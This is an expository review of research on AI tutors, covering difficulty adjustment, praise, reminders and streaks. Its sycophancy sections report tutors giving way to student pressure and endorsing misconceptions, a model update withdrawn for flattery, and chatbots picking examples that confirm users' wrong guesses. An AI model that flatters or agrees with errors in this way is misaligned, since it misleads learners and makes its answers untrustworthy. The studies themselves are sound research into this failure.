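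In *Evaluation of the Impact of Question Difficulty on Engagement and Learning*, Papoušek, Stanislav and Pelánek (2016) randomly assigned about 37,000 users of a free geography website to one of four target error rates. This was the largest of these trials to measure learning with a common set of questions, and its results followed a different pattern.

| Target share of wrong answers | Still practising after 10 questions | Came back after more than 10 hours |
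|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89.2% | 15.2% |
| 20% | 87.0% | 16.0% |
| 35% | 84.0% | 16.6% |
| 50% | 81.2% | 16.8% |

The version with easy questions kept the most users practising over the first ten questions, so a developer who judged only by that stage would have chosen it. But its users were slightly less likely to come back than those in any other group. By 100 questions its early advantage had gone, and about 26% of users in every group were still practising.

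The easiest version, with the 5% target, was also the worst for learning. To compare the groups fairly, every tenth question was about a randomly chosen place, whatever the user's target. On these questions the 5% group improved most slowly, while the other three groups differed little. Differences in who kept practising may explain some of the gap. On the map of European states, for example, people who already knew more tended to leave the easiest version early, so those who remained had started from a lower level. The other three groups' experiences also differed less than their targets suggest, because on most maps their actual error rates were similar after about 40 questions.

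The trial suggests that a target of 95% success is probably too easy for learning facts, but it does not show which rate between 50% and 80% is best. Users most often called the difficulty appropriate when they were getting about 30% of questions wrong. Even at that rate, at least a third wanted easier or harder questions.

Letting students choose the difficulty has had mixed results. In *Is difficulty overrated?*, experiments with an online educational game, moderately difficult levels motivated players most when they had picked the level themselves. When the game assigned a level without telling them, the easiest level motivated them most. Children in Math Garden seemed to appreciate having a choice, but *Self-adapting the success rate when practicing math* (2016), an experiment with 192 of them, found that the choice improved neither how much they practised nor their skills.

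How often students return is also a poor guide to which method teaches better. *Large-scale randomized experiment reveals machine learning helps people learn and remember more* (2020) compared three ways of choosing questions in a learning app. Learners were about 50% more likely to return within four to seven days with either a machine-learning method or a difficulty-based one than with random selection. But the median forgetting rate was 40% lower with the machine-learning method than with the difficulty-based one.

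### How the Taipei algorithm chose problems

All these experiments predate AI tutors built on language models. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested difficulty adjustment alongside such a tutor in a five-month Python course for high school students in Taipei. Students watched recorded lectures and then solved practice problems with help from a chatbot based on GPT-4o, instructed to withhold answers until a student had made a substantial effort. Each of the ten modules had 40 problems at four levels, from easy to very hard, and homework usually required 15 of them. Students could submit code as often as they liked but had to solve each problem before seeing the next.

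Under those rules, ordinary knowledge tracing gets little information from students' answers, because every student's last answer to a problem is correct and the first is usually wrong, often due to a missing bracket or similar slip. The number of attempts is more informative, but some students resubmit after changing only a space. The team had a language model read each student's submissions and count only those that changed the logic or function of the code. This count of serious attempts explained 14% of the variation in learning outcomes, compared with 8% for the raw count.

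The algorithm describes each student in each module with three numbers: a starting level, a ceiling and a learning speed. It expresses skill as effort, meaning the number of serious attempts the student would need on a standard problem. Effort falls with practice towards a floor, which represents the student's ceiling of skill:

next effort = floor + (current effort − floor) × e^(−speed × (1.2 + level))

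The difficulty level runs from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard). For a student whose required effort starts at five attempts, with a floor of two and a speed of 0.2, one easy problem lowers that effort to 4.4, and one very hard problem lowers it to 3.3. The drop is larger for the very hard problem because Chung and colleagues assumed, rather than found, that students learn more from harder problems.

A new student's starting level, ceiling and speed are unknown, so the algorithm estimates them with a particle filter. It keeps a list of candidate profiles drawn from earlier data, each with its own values for these three numbers, and gives each profile a probability. After every problem, it multiplies each probability by the chance that a student with that profile would make the observed number of attempts, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

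Suppose the list has only two profiles, equally likely and identical except for learning speeds of 0.1 and 0.4. The algorithm predicts that a hard problem will take the slow learner about 11 serious attempts and the fast learner about 8. If the student needs 7, the probability of the fast profile rises from 50% to about 71%. The next observation will change it again.

Chat messages affect the starting probabilities. Before each module, a separate model predicts whether the student is a fast or slow learner. It uses earlier behaviour, including time per problem, serious attempts and a language model's rating of the student's chats. Asking how a line of code works earns a higher rating than demanding the answer. Adding signals from language models moderately improved the predictions. Given one fast and one slow learner, the model would rank them correctly about 72% of the time, up from 64%.

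To pick a problem, the algorithm simulates the next ten problems 50 times for each of the four possible levels and chooses the level with the highest average total reward. It repeats the calculation after each real problem, using its updated estimates.

The reward is 1 when a problem's level matches the student's estimated skill, and it drops by 0.25 for each level of mismatch. The researchers set the matching levels by hand. A student should move to medium problems when 60% of the initial gap between effort and floor remains, to hard ones at 40% and to very hard ones at 20%. For a student with a speed of 0.2, perfect matching would mean three easy problems, one medium, one hard and then only very hard ones. At a speed of 0.5, the very hard problems would begin with the third. (The course also required every student to complete at least two problems at each of the three upper levels.)

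The algorithm was therefore designed to move students to harder problems as their estimated skill grew. Its reward did not include time on the platform, messages or return visits. It also left out the exam score, so matching difficulty to skill was still a proxy for learning. Chung and colleagues chose this proxy partly because they expected well-matched problems to keep students engaged.

Some of the algorithm's more elaborate parts may have contributed little. In a simulation based on pilot data, the full algorithm earned an average reward of 0.942 out of 1, compared with 0.935 without the signals from language models in its starting estimates and 0.931 when it looked only one problem ahead. A fixed sequence of problems earned 0.578. The simulation assumed the researchers' own model of learning was correct, so it can't show how much real students would learn from any of these versions.

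### What happened to exam scores

The trial enrolled 1,047 students from ten schools and randomly assigned each to either problems chosen by the algorithm or a fixed sequence from easy to hard. Both groups had the same lectures, problem bank and chatbot. At the end, students took a two-hour handwritten exam without digital devices, and external graders marked it. The exam took place up to about two weeks after the last homework deadline and months after the first modules, so it tested retention as well as unaided skill.

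Among the 770 students in the main analysis, the adaptive group scored 0.15 SD higher than the fixed-sequence group, or about 3.5 points on a 100-point exam. The fixed-sequence group averaged 32 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.28 SD, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

The result also depends on which students are included. Chung and colleagues excluded 94 students who did not take the exam and 29 whom proctors had flagged for cheating, as they had planned before the trial. They also excluded 154 final-year students, who had started early on an accelerated schedule. Because of delays, the algorithm became active only about halfway through those students' course. This is a sensible reason to exclude them, but including them lowers the estimate to about 0.11 SD, which is no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. The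 two groups lost almost the same share of students overall, so uneven dropout is unlikely to explain the gain.

Beginners gained 0.215 SD, while students who already had some Python skill gained almost nothing (0.008 SD). A fixed sequence that suits the middle of a class may move at the wrong pace for many beginners. But the difference between the two groups' gains is uncertain (p = 0.066), so the trial is only suggestive evidence that prior skill changes the effect.

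Chung and colleagues list five earlier trials that compared adaptive sequences with ascending, spiral or rule-based ones and found no significant gain in mathematics test scores. The largest had 212 students. A trial of that size would usually fail to detect an effect of 0.15 SD, so these findings don't contradict the Taipei result. One trial with 265 second-grade students did find higher scores with a bandit algorithm than with an expert's sequence.

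The Taipei trial also varied the chatbot's teaching style at random. Some students had a tutor that asked them to explain their reasoning, some had one that emphasised repetition and feedback, and the rest had one that acted like a study partner. Exam scores did not differ meaningfully between these styles. The order of the problems appears to have mattered more in this course than the tutor's style.

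### Did engagement produce the gain?

Chung and colleagues attribute the gain to greater engagement, which they measured as total time on the platform and total attempts. Students with adaptive sequences spent about three more minutes on each problem. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, they spent about an hour on each module, compared with half an hour or less for the other group. The two groups completed nearly the same number of problems, since most students stopped at the required number.

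The researchers used mediation analysis to test whether the extra work explained the higher scores. They first estimated how much the adaptive sequence increased time on the platform, then how much scores rose with time among otherwise similar students. Multiplying the two estimates gives the part of the gain explained by the extra time. By this calculation, extra time accounted for the whole gain. In a separate calculation, extra attempts accounted for nearly all of it.

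The first step is sound because students were randomly assigned to the adaptive sequence. The second is weaker because students chose how long to work, and determined students may also revise more for the exam. The researchers adjusted for self-reported motivation and prior skill, but a survey measures determination only roughly. They calculate that the estimated effect through time would vanish if the unmeasured influences on time and on exam scores had a moderate correlation of about 0.3. They do not present the mediation result as necessarily causal.

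The adaptive group may also have spent more time simply because its problems were harder on average. The algorithm's formula predicts that a student will make four times as many attempts on a very hard problem as on an easy one at the same skill level. Harder homework would likely take more minutes and attempts even if students were no more interested in it. The adaptive group's chats were rated higher in quality, which fits deeper engagement, but harder problems may also prompt better questions.

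Harder problems might therefore have produced the gain even without personalisation. The researchers looked for evidence of this in their pilot, a summer course in which some students had received problems of random difficulty. Among 28 of those students, harder practice had no statistically significant relationship with exam scores, but so small a sample rules out very little. The estimate was positive, at 0.42 SD for each additional level of difficulty. If it were right, problems about a third of a level harder would be enough to produce the entire gain of the main trial.

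One pattern in the pilot counts against this explanation. Harder problems seemed to help students with prior Python experience more than beginners, whereas in the main trial the students who gained were beginners. But that comparison also rests on 28 students. A better test would give a third group the same mix of easy and hard problems as the adaptive group, but in an order unrelated to each student's progress.

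### Six to nine months of schooling

Chung and colleagues also express the gain of 0.15 SD as six to nine extra months of schooling, according to some estimates. They used a World Bank framework in which students in high-performing school systems improve by about 0.20 to 0.30 SD in a year, so 0.15 SD is half to three-quarters of a year's progress.

The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison is weak because the annual figures describe broad skills that students build over many years, while the Taipei exam covered one introductory course. A beginner who takes a year of Python lessons should improve by far more than 0.30 SD on a Python exam, so 0.15 SD would correspond to much less than six months of Python teaching. The conversion also omits the uncertainty in the estimate, whose confidence interval converts to a range from less than one month to about 17 months.

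Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". The 3.5 exam points are easier to interpret. If scores follow a bell curve, the gain would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. That would be worthwhile for a change that only reorders practice problems and adds no teaching time, although the students did spend more time practising. They had also volunteered for a course that could strengthen their college applications, and less motivated students might give up on harder problems.

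### Asking a language model to adjust the difficulty

A developer can add difficulty adjustment to an AI tutor with much less work by putting one line in the prompt: "If the student is struggling, make the next problem easier; if the student is doing well, make it harder." The language model then has to judge from the conversation how the student is doing, decide how much to change the difficulty, and write a problem at the new level. The program has no target success rate and stores no estimate of the student's ability that it could check against later answers.

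An AI tutor should be able to make large changes in difficulty, since nearly any model can identify 1/5 + 2/5 as easier than 3/4 + 1/6. Smaller differences are harder to judge, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* They gave more than 20 models questions from medical, English and college admission exams, along with the correct answers, and asked them to rate each question's difficulty. They then compared the ratings with results from real test-takers.

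The average correlation was 0.28, where 1 means a perfect match in ranking and 0 means no relationship. The best model, GPT-4.1, reached 0.44. A model at that level would put two randomly chosen questions in the right order about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The average was higher for SAT mathematics (0.41) than for medical questions (0.13).

More capable models were not reliably better. GPT-5 scored 0.34, below the older GPT-4.1. Newer models may do better, but being good at solving problems doesn't guarantee it, because a question that many students get wrong may be trivial for the model. The ratings also clustered towards the easy end, which means the models overestimated what students could do. A tutor with this bias would tend to give harder problems than intended, and students who are already struggling would be the most likely to suffer.

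Asking a model to imagine a weak, average or strong student had inconsistent effects. Averaging the ratings from all versions of the prompt worked better, raising GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47.

Teachers also find it hard to judge how difficult a question will be. Zotos, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty*, asked three professors to predict what percentage of students would correctly answer true-or-false exam questions on machine learning. The professors had limited success at telling easy questions from hard ones, and Gemini 2.5 did better when asked directly. The researchers got better results still by measuring how uncertain language models were when answering the questions, then using student results from 42 questions to learn how that uncertainty relates to difficulty for students.

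Evaluations of prompt-based tutors often don't measure learning. Liu et al. (2025), in *LPITutor*, describe a tutor that adds the student's level and past questions to a GPT-3.5 prompt. They assessed its replies on qualities such as accuracy, clarity and fit with the intended difficulty, which don't show whether students can solve more problems afterwards. A model can also receive higher ratings for its replies despite being bad at following a teaching plan. In the comparison by Borchers and Shou, the smallest model was rated higher for response quality but often failed to follow critical instructions.

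A language model can still write the problems if a separate algorithm tracks the student. In Taipei, GPT-4o wrote problems at a requested level, teaching assistants checked them, and the algorithm chose the level for each student. Mislabelled problems remain a risk. If a "hard" problem is really easy, students will solve it in a few attempts and the algorithm will overestimate their progress.

The Elo method can correct such labels as answers come in. Suppose a language model gives a new problem a difficulty of 0, which predicts that half of students with an ability of 0 will solve it, but only 30% do. Each failure raises the rating a little, and with enough answers it will settle near 0.85. The tutor can then save the problem for stronger students.

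## Praise and encouragement during a lesson

Many AI tutors add encouragement when they correct a student's wrong answer. Researchers have often asked students and teachers whether they like this encouragement, but have less often tested what students can do on their own afterwards.

### Where the encouragement comes from

The simplest source of encouragement is the system prompt, the standing instructions a language model receives with each conversation. A line such as "You are a patient, encouraging tutor" makes the tutor treat every student in the same manner, whatever they do. *Will It Teach as Intended?* (Riahi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 27 middle school teachers who wrote instructions for their own chatbots. The chatbots' replies matched the intended persona in 81.5% of cases, but the intended teaching purpose in only 59.3%. It seems easier to set a chatbot's manner with a prompt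 than to make it teach as intended.

Encouragement can also follow a rule based on the student's apparent emotion. *MathBuddy* (Kar, Böss and colleagues, 2025) describes a mathematics tutor that guesses a student's emotion from messages and a webcam. Its prompt tells the language model to motivate students whose emotion is negative and challenge those whose emotion is positive. Boredom, confusion and frustration all count as negative, so a confused student gets the same treatment as a bored one. When participants later checked the labels, they rejected about four in ten of the negative ones, so much of the encouragement went to people who weren't unhappy.

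The third source is training. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers have people compare pairs of replies and train a second model to predict which reply people will prefer. They then adjust the language model until its replies score well with the second model. If people prefer replies that flatter them, the language model learns to flatter without being instructed to. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated an AI with an objective manner 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. The company attributed the flattery to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. An algorithm that chooses between prompts can also settle on a praising style, as a Dutch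 one did.

### One wrong answer, three replies

Leila correctly rewrites 3/4 + 1/6 as 9/12 + 2/12, but then adds the denominators again and answers 11/24. The versions of the tutor's reply below differ only in their opening. After it, the tutor always says, "The 24 isn't right yet. What do you get when you add twelfths to twelfths?"

| Version | Opening | What the opening tells Leila |
|---|---|---|
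| Bare correction | None | Nothing about her first step, so she may think the twelfths were wrong too |
| Praise of effort on a specific step | "You took the trouble to rewrite both fractions as twelfths, and that step is right." | She can keep the twelfths, and the extra work was worth it |
| General praise | "Great job! You're really good at this!" | Nothing about the fractions, and something about herself that the next sentence seems to contradict |

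The second opening would help Leila even if she ignored the praise, because it confirms a step. This makes praise hard to study, because if she does better after that reply, the reason could be the praise or the information. A fair test would need a fourth version containing only "Both fractions are now correctly in twelfths."

General praise also loses its value with use. If the tutor says "Great job!" after both right and wrong answers, Leila can't tell from the praise which answers were right.

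### Why encouragement might help, and why it might not

The argument for encouragement is that it can affect what students do after a mistake. A student who takes an error as proof of having no talent for mathematics may stop, while one who believes that effort leads to improvement is more likely to try again and so get more practice. Praise that connects a success to something the student did could strengthen that belief.

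However, feedback doesn't reliably work this way. In *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (1996), Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi combined 607 effects from earlier experiments. Feedback improved performance by about 0.4 SD on average, but made it worse in more than a third of cases. These figures cover many kinds of feedback, not just praise. Kluger and DeNisi argue that feedback works less well when it moves attention from the task to the self, which praise can do. For example, "You're really good at this" may lead Leila to wonder whether she is, when she should be thinking about twelfths.

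The effect of praise may also depend on what is being praised. In *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance* (1998), Claudia Mueller and Carol Dweck told fifth graders that they had done well on a set of puzzles, and praised some for being smart and others for working hard. All the children then struggled with a much harder set. Afterwards, those praised for intelligence were less keen to continue than those praised for effort. On a third set, about as hard as the first, the children praised for intelligence solved fewer puzzles than they had at the start, while those praised for effort solved more.

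Designers of AI tutors should be careful with this result, because the praise came from an adult and followed a real success, whereas an AI tutor often praises students while they are failing. The experiments also measured performance within a single session. When Yue Li and Timothy Bates retested the idea with Chinese schoolchildren in 2019, praise for intelligence did not harm performance. Praising a specific step is still safer, because it at least gives the student some information.

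Students may also discount praise because of who gives it. Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, describe an older study in which some students who believed a computer had assessed their essays dismissed its compliments because they assumed it was programmed to say the same to everyone. That assumption is nearly correct for an AI tutor with a fixed encouraging persona.

### Tutors that respond to emotion

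Around 2010, Sidney D'Mello, Art Graesser and colleagues ran an early test of emotional support in AutoTutor, an older conversational system. They built a version that checked the dialogue and the student's face and posture for boredom, confusion and frustration. When it detected one of these, it responded supportively, for example by saying that the material was difficult. They compared it with the ordinary version, which responded only to what students said about the subject.

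Students who knew little about the subject learned more from the supportive version, but only in their second session. Students who knew more did not benefit. This may be because beginners have more failures to recover from, and reassurance may mean little before anything has gone wrong. The pattern is also a reason not to give every student the same warmth from the first message.

Thirty people aged 15 to 55 used MathBuddy, a recent counterpart, with its emotion features on and off. They generally gave higher ratings when the features were on, and their positive facial expressions lasted slightly longer, averaging 1.14 seconds instead of 0.93. Kar and colleagues gave mathematics tests before and after the sessions, but they cite only the ratings and expressions in support of the system. The difference in expressions is weak evidence of a better lesson because it is small and, as they acknowledge,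 a smile can also be a sign of sarcasm or frustration.

Proposals in this area go beyond what trials have tested. *Motivating Learners Through Psychology-Informed Language Models* (Vieira and Li, 2026) describes a tutor that recognises a learner's emotions and goals, remembers them between sessions and selects a motivational strategy. The design is conceptual, and no experiment has shown whether students learn more from it.

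### What experiments on tone have measured

Few experiments vary the warmth of a language-model tutor and then measure what students can do without the tutor. The Taipei Python trial came fairly close. Students who used its study-partner chatbot got about the same exam scores as students who used the other two styles. The styles also differed in how they taught, so the trial can't isolate the effect of friendliness, but it gives no reason to expect a large one.

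Vu and colleagues isolated the effect of who students believe is being kind to them. They gave 27 computing students two tutoring sessions by text chat, one supposedly with a human and one supposedly with an AI, but the same person typed the replies in both. Students rated their connection to the "human" tutor higher, with a median score of 19 out of 24 against 16 for the "AI", but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Students felt equally competent with both. The experiment had no learning test.

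The interviews help explain the scores. Eleven students questioned whether an AI could really connect with them or care about them. One objected to the "AI" tutor's "haha" because nobody was laughing, but another said that "nice thinking" from the same tutor was a reason to keep going. Five students felt more pressure or anxiety with the "human" tutor, which made some of them try harder. Three found it discouraging when a tutor offered to give them the answer, because they took the offer as a sign that the tutor had lost confidence in them, and encouraging words may not make up for that.

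### Agreeing with a wrong answer

Warmth does more obvious harm when it stops a tutor from correcting a mistake. Researchers call a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, at the expense of accuracy, sycophancy. *Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) found that older OpenAI models were up to 15 percentage points less accurate when the student mentioned a wrong answer in the question. Mentioning the right answer raised accuracy by about as much, so such a tutor is most accurate when the student already has the right answer.

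Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested how AI tutors respond when a student pushes back. In each scripted conversation, a student stated a misconception, the tutor replied, and the student then pressed it to agree by appealing to authority ("my notes say I'm right"), pleading not to be told the answer was wrong, or using jargon from a more advanced topic. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since overtaken by newer models, endorsed or seriously blurred the misconception in 14.1% of 4,529 replies.

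GPT-5.2 gave way most often to the emotional plea (18.1%) and least often to the jargon (7.7%). Claude showed the reverse pattern, at 8.9% for the plea and 17.9% for the jargon. A developer who tests only one kind of pressure could therefore pick the wrong model.

The true rate may be higher than 14.1%. The same two models did the first round of judging, and GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies. The researchers reviewed the 530 replies on which the judges disagreed and decided that 520 were failures. They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed and found that 10 were failures. If that share held for all the replies both judges passed, the overall rate would be about 23%. Because the students were scripted, the test measures how often a tutor gives way under pressure, but not how often real students apply such pressure or what they come to believe.

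A tutor can be kind and still address a mistake. If Leila asks it not to tell her she's wrong, it can say that using twelfths was a good idea, then ask whether 11/24 is more or less than the 3/4 she started with. She can then see for herself that adding to 3/4 should not give a smaller number.

Bo and colleagues tested how a chatbot's agreement affects learners. They had 24 students new to machine learning fix two faulty programs, each with a different chatbot. One chatbot confirmed the student's misconceptions and the other corrected them, but their tone was otherwise similar. Students took a quiz about their beliefs before and after each task, and rated how sure they were.

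Students' wrong beliefs moved towards the truth with the correcting chatbot but did not improve significantly with the agreeing one. The number of correct beliefs didn't differ significantly between the two, so the correction mainly changed how sure students were. The difference was larger in their programs, where students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the agreeing one. Yet 71% noticed no difference between the chatbots, and they rated both as about equally helpful. The experiment had only 24 students and quizzed them straight after the task, so it can't show how long the misconceptions last. But it suggests that developers can't rely on students to report the problem.

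A tutor can also mislead by choosing examples that fit a mistaken idea. Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied this with a number game in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to find the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. Many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. If a chatbot then offers 8-10-12, the example fits both rules but seems to confirm the guess.

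This would mislead even a perfectly logical person. Suppose the narrow rule would produce 8-10-12 one time in ten, and the true rule one time in a hundred. Someone who initially thinks the two rules equally likely should become 91% sure of the narrow rule, because 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) = 0.91. A second such example would raise that to 99%. This reasoning would be sound if the examples were selected at random, but the chatbot picked them to match the guess.

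The experiment began with 557 adults. Of those who saw random examples, 29.5% found the rule, compared with only 5.9% of those who used an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot. The ordinary chatbot's users also grew more confident, by about as much as people using a chatbot instructed to confirm their guesses. Another chatbot was told to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent, but not which examples to choose, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. The extra flattery therefore didn't reduce success below the ordinary chatbot's rate, and the choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the compliments.

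This was a five-minute game, not a lesson, but a mathematics tutor could make the same mistake. If Leila thinks that the common denominator is always the larger of the two, 1/2 + 1/4 and 2/3 + 1/6 will seem to confirm it. However warmly the tutor presents the problems, she needs one like 3/4 + 1/6 to find out that she's wrong.

### Why high ratings for empathy don't show learning

Educators often rate AI tutors as more empathetic than human ones. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 35 people who reported teaching experience to compare conversations without knowing who the tutors were. For empathy, 80% of them chose the AI tutor more often than the human. The average preference was modest, at 0.65 on a scale from −5 (all five raters of a conversation preferred the human) to +5 (all five preferred the AI).

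The comparison may also have put the human tutors at a disadvantage. They knew that a language model was playing the student, so they had little reason to be comforting, and their messages contained typing errors. The raters saw only the first five turns of each conversation. The most important limitation is that software played the student in every conversation, so the ratings measure how empathetic a tutor looks to an adult reader, not whether that empathy helps anyone learn.

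Learners' own ratings can be misleading too. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), participants rated explanations of the correct answer as more effective than seeing the answer alone, but the explanations did not reliably improve learning. In *TACT* (2026), 50 English learners compared a trained tutor with the model it was built on. They rated the trained tutor higher, with the largest gain for encouragement (0.58 points on a seven-point scale) and the smallest for help in correcting their own errors (0.20). A developer who looked only at the average rating would miss this difference.

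A reply that reads well can still fail with a particular student. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms, human tutors supervised Google's LearnLM and approved the vast majority of its messages. One tutor praised its questions, but another described overriding it because students had often become frustrated and lost interest in the problem. When that happens, explaining can be more considerate than asking another question.

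### What students want

Students disagree about how AI tutors should talk to them. In *Co-Designing LLM Tutors for Student Success*, Rai, Chen and colleagues (2025) report on an introductory Python course at Georgia State University where students tried several AI tutors. Some appreciated messages like "Great job!" and others found them distracting. Some wanted a conversational tone, while others preferred short bullet points.

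A student who enjoys the warmth might also come to depend on it. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that praise from an AI may at first raise users' belief in their abilities, but that constant flattery could lead to overconfidence and emotional dependence. In *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), an affirming chatbot lowered the self-reliance of simulated students. Neither paper provides direct evidence that children grow attached to a warm tutor. The experiments with MathBuddy and with the supposedly human tutor don't provide it either, because all participants were 15 or older. Too little is known to say how common or harmful such attachment might be, so it makes sense to watch how children use a warm tutor over months.

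Rai and colleagues propose making motivational messages opt-in, so that only students who want encouragement receive it. This takes little work to implement and respects what students say they want. The setting should control only compliments, because a student who declines "Great job!" still needs to know which step was right.

An opt-in setting would also make it harder to find out whether the messages work. Students who switch them on may be more anxious or more motivated than those who don't, and these differences would also affect their scores. A developer could avoid this problem by randomly assigning students who opt in to get the messages either immediately or a few weeks later, and giving both groups an unaided test before the second group's messages begin.

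## Reminders, goals and streaks between lessons

Encouragement inside a lesson reaches Leila only while she has the tutor open. Between lessons, the tutor can contact her by phone notification, email or text message, or through an adult such as her teacher. Any such system needs a way to choose whom to contact, when, and with what words.

### Whom to contact, and when

Sending reminders to the students most likely to practise after one wastes messages, because many of those students would have practised anyway. Suppose that 90% of daily users come back with a reminder and 89% without one, while for students who have been away for a week the figures are 12% and 6%. A hundred reminders would then bring back one extra student if sent to daily users, and six if sent to the lapsed students. To measure these differences, a developer has to withhold reminders from a random part of each group.

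Meta (2022) used similar reasoning on Instagram. It identified very active users who were likely to see more content without a prompt, and reports that this let it send fewer notifications while improving users' experience. People who receive too many notifications may also switch them off and miss later ones. In *Is now a good time?*, O'Brien, Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to decide when Twitter should send a notification, which improved user retention in a live experiment. Both companies wanted people to keep using a social network, so their results support the methods but don't show that students would benefit.

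### How Duolingo's bandit chose the words

The language-learning app Duolingo published an unusually detailed account of how it chose the wording of its reminders in *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications* (Kevin Yancey and Burr Settles, 2020). The algorithm predates AI tutors built on language models and only picked from messages that staff had written in advance.

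The messages were templates filled in with details such as the language or the length of the learner's streak. Some templates suited only certain people or days. The app had previously picked templates at random. Duolingo began by analysing about 200 million reminders sent over roughly five weeks. It assigned a reward to a reminder if the learner then completed a lesson, and its dataset records whether the learner did so within two hours.

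A simple average of these rewards would be misleading. A template about streaks goes only to people who have one, and they often practise whatever the message says. The algorithm therefore compared each template with the others that the same kind of learner could have received:

score = (return rate with this template − return rate with other templates) / return rate with other templates

Suppose 60% of learners return after a streak message, and 59% of similar learners return after other messages. The streak message then scores about 0.02. If 22% return after a general message and 20% of similar learners return after other messages, the general message scores 0.10, although far fewer of its recipients return.

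The next step was a penalty for repetition. Duolingo had found that new messages worked better than familiar ones, whereas an ordinary bandit keeps reusing its best option. The algorithm subtracted a penalty that faded with time:

today's score = score − penalty × 0.5^(days since last use / half-life)

With an invented penalty of 0.12 and a half-life of ten days, the general message scores 0.04 ten days after its last use. A less effective message that the learner has never seen, with a score of 0.05, would rank above it. After twenty days the general message scores 0.07 and ranks first again. The algorithm gave higher-scoring messages a better chance of selection but still sometimes sent the others.

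Yancey and Settles reported that the bandit raised daily active users by 0.5% and new-user retention by 2%. Both figures measure use of the app. The bandit's reward was the same for an easy review as for a difficult new lesson, and it did not depend on what the learner remembered.

Duolingo has assessed learning separately. In a 2021 study, Xiangying Jiang and colleagues found that people who had finished the beginners' material in its Spanish or French course read and listened about as well as university students who had studied the language for four semesters. The study tested only people who had finished that material, so it can't show whether reminders help people learn.

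The company has also kept testing its wording. Neowin, a technology news site, describes a tool called Expurrimenter that compares versions of a message during translation. A language model could write many more versions, but a bandit evaluates a template by sending it thousands of times. If the model writes a new message for each student, each message goes out only once, which is too few times to measure its return rate. The developer would have to score broader features, such as whether a message mentions yesterday's mistake, or have the model write a fixed set of templates for people to check.

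### When a message does not fit

A bandit can also send a good message on a day when the person can't act on it. Karine and Marlin (2025), in *Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States*, studied this with simulated people in a health program, not students. Each day for up to 50 days, a bandit could send one of three messages encouraging a person to walk, or send nothing. It had no information about whether the person was able to walk that day.

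The simulator gives each person a risk score and removes them from the program when the score reaches 1. A well-matched message lowers the score by a tenth. In the harsher version, any message to someone who can't walk raises it by at least 0.4, so three in a row are enough to make that person drop out. None of the ordinary bandit's runs in this version lasted the full 50 days when people often became unable to walk but usually recovered within a day.

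Karine and Marlin then added a language model that read each simulated person's description of their condition, such as "I twisted my ankle", and could block that day's message. This produced many more steps when the simulated people were often unable to walk, but made little difference when they were rarely unable to. Part of the benefit came simply from skipping messages, because people responded less as they got used to frequent messages, and their responsiveness recovered on days without one. The bandit optimized only for the next result, so it sent more messages than was best over the whole program.

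The researchers built the link between bad messages and dropout into the simulator, so the experiment shows what follows from that assumption but can't confirm it. For Leila, a bad message could be a cheerful reminder to practise fractions on a day when she is ill. A trial with students would be needed to show whether a few such messages make her ignore the rest.

### Streaks and the smallest lesson that counts

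A streak counts consecutive days with some practice. It draws on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1979. A learner who skips practice on the first day loses almost nothing, but skipping after 36 days resets a count that took over a month to build.

Reminders can draw attention to that loss. Deconstructor of Fun, a site that analyses apps, shows a Duolingo notification in which a cartoon character says, "It would be a bummer to lose that 36 day streak." Lenny's Newsletter's *How Duolingo reignited user growth*, by a former head of product, lists work on streaks, notifications and leaderboards among the first big successes in reviving the company's slow growth in daily users.

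Duolingo also offers a "streak freeze", which preserves the count through a missed day, so a brief illness doesn't reset a streak built over months. It also makes the streak a less accurate measure of practice, because a 100-day streak may include days without any.

Streak length is only loosely related to practice time if a very short exercise is enough to extend a streak. Suppose Leila does a two-minute review every night for 30 days. She has a 30-day streak and one hour of practice. A classmate who works for 40 minutes every Tuesday and Saturday practices for more than five hours in the same month, but never has a streak longer than one day.

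Evidence that people do the minimum to keep a streak comes from GitHub, where programmers share code. In 2016 it removed the streak counters from users' profiles without warning. Lukas Moldon, Markus Strohmaier and Johannes Wachs later found that long streaks became less common, weekend activity fell, and there were fewer days on which a programmer made exactly one contribution. Programmers had probably made some of those single contributions mainly to keep a streak going. The study compared programmers' behaviour before and after the change, without a randomized control group, but a student with a streak has the same incentive to do just enough to keep it.

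A designer can make a streak more meaningful by changing what counts toward it. The tutor could require the student to solve, without hints, one problem of a type they recently got wrong. It could also count weeks with two proper sessions instead of counting days, which would give the classmate a streak too.

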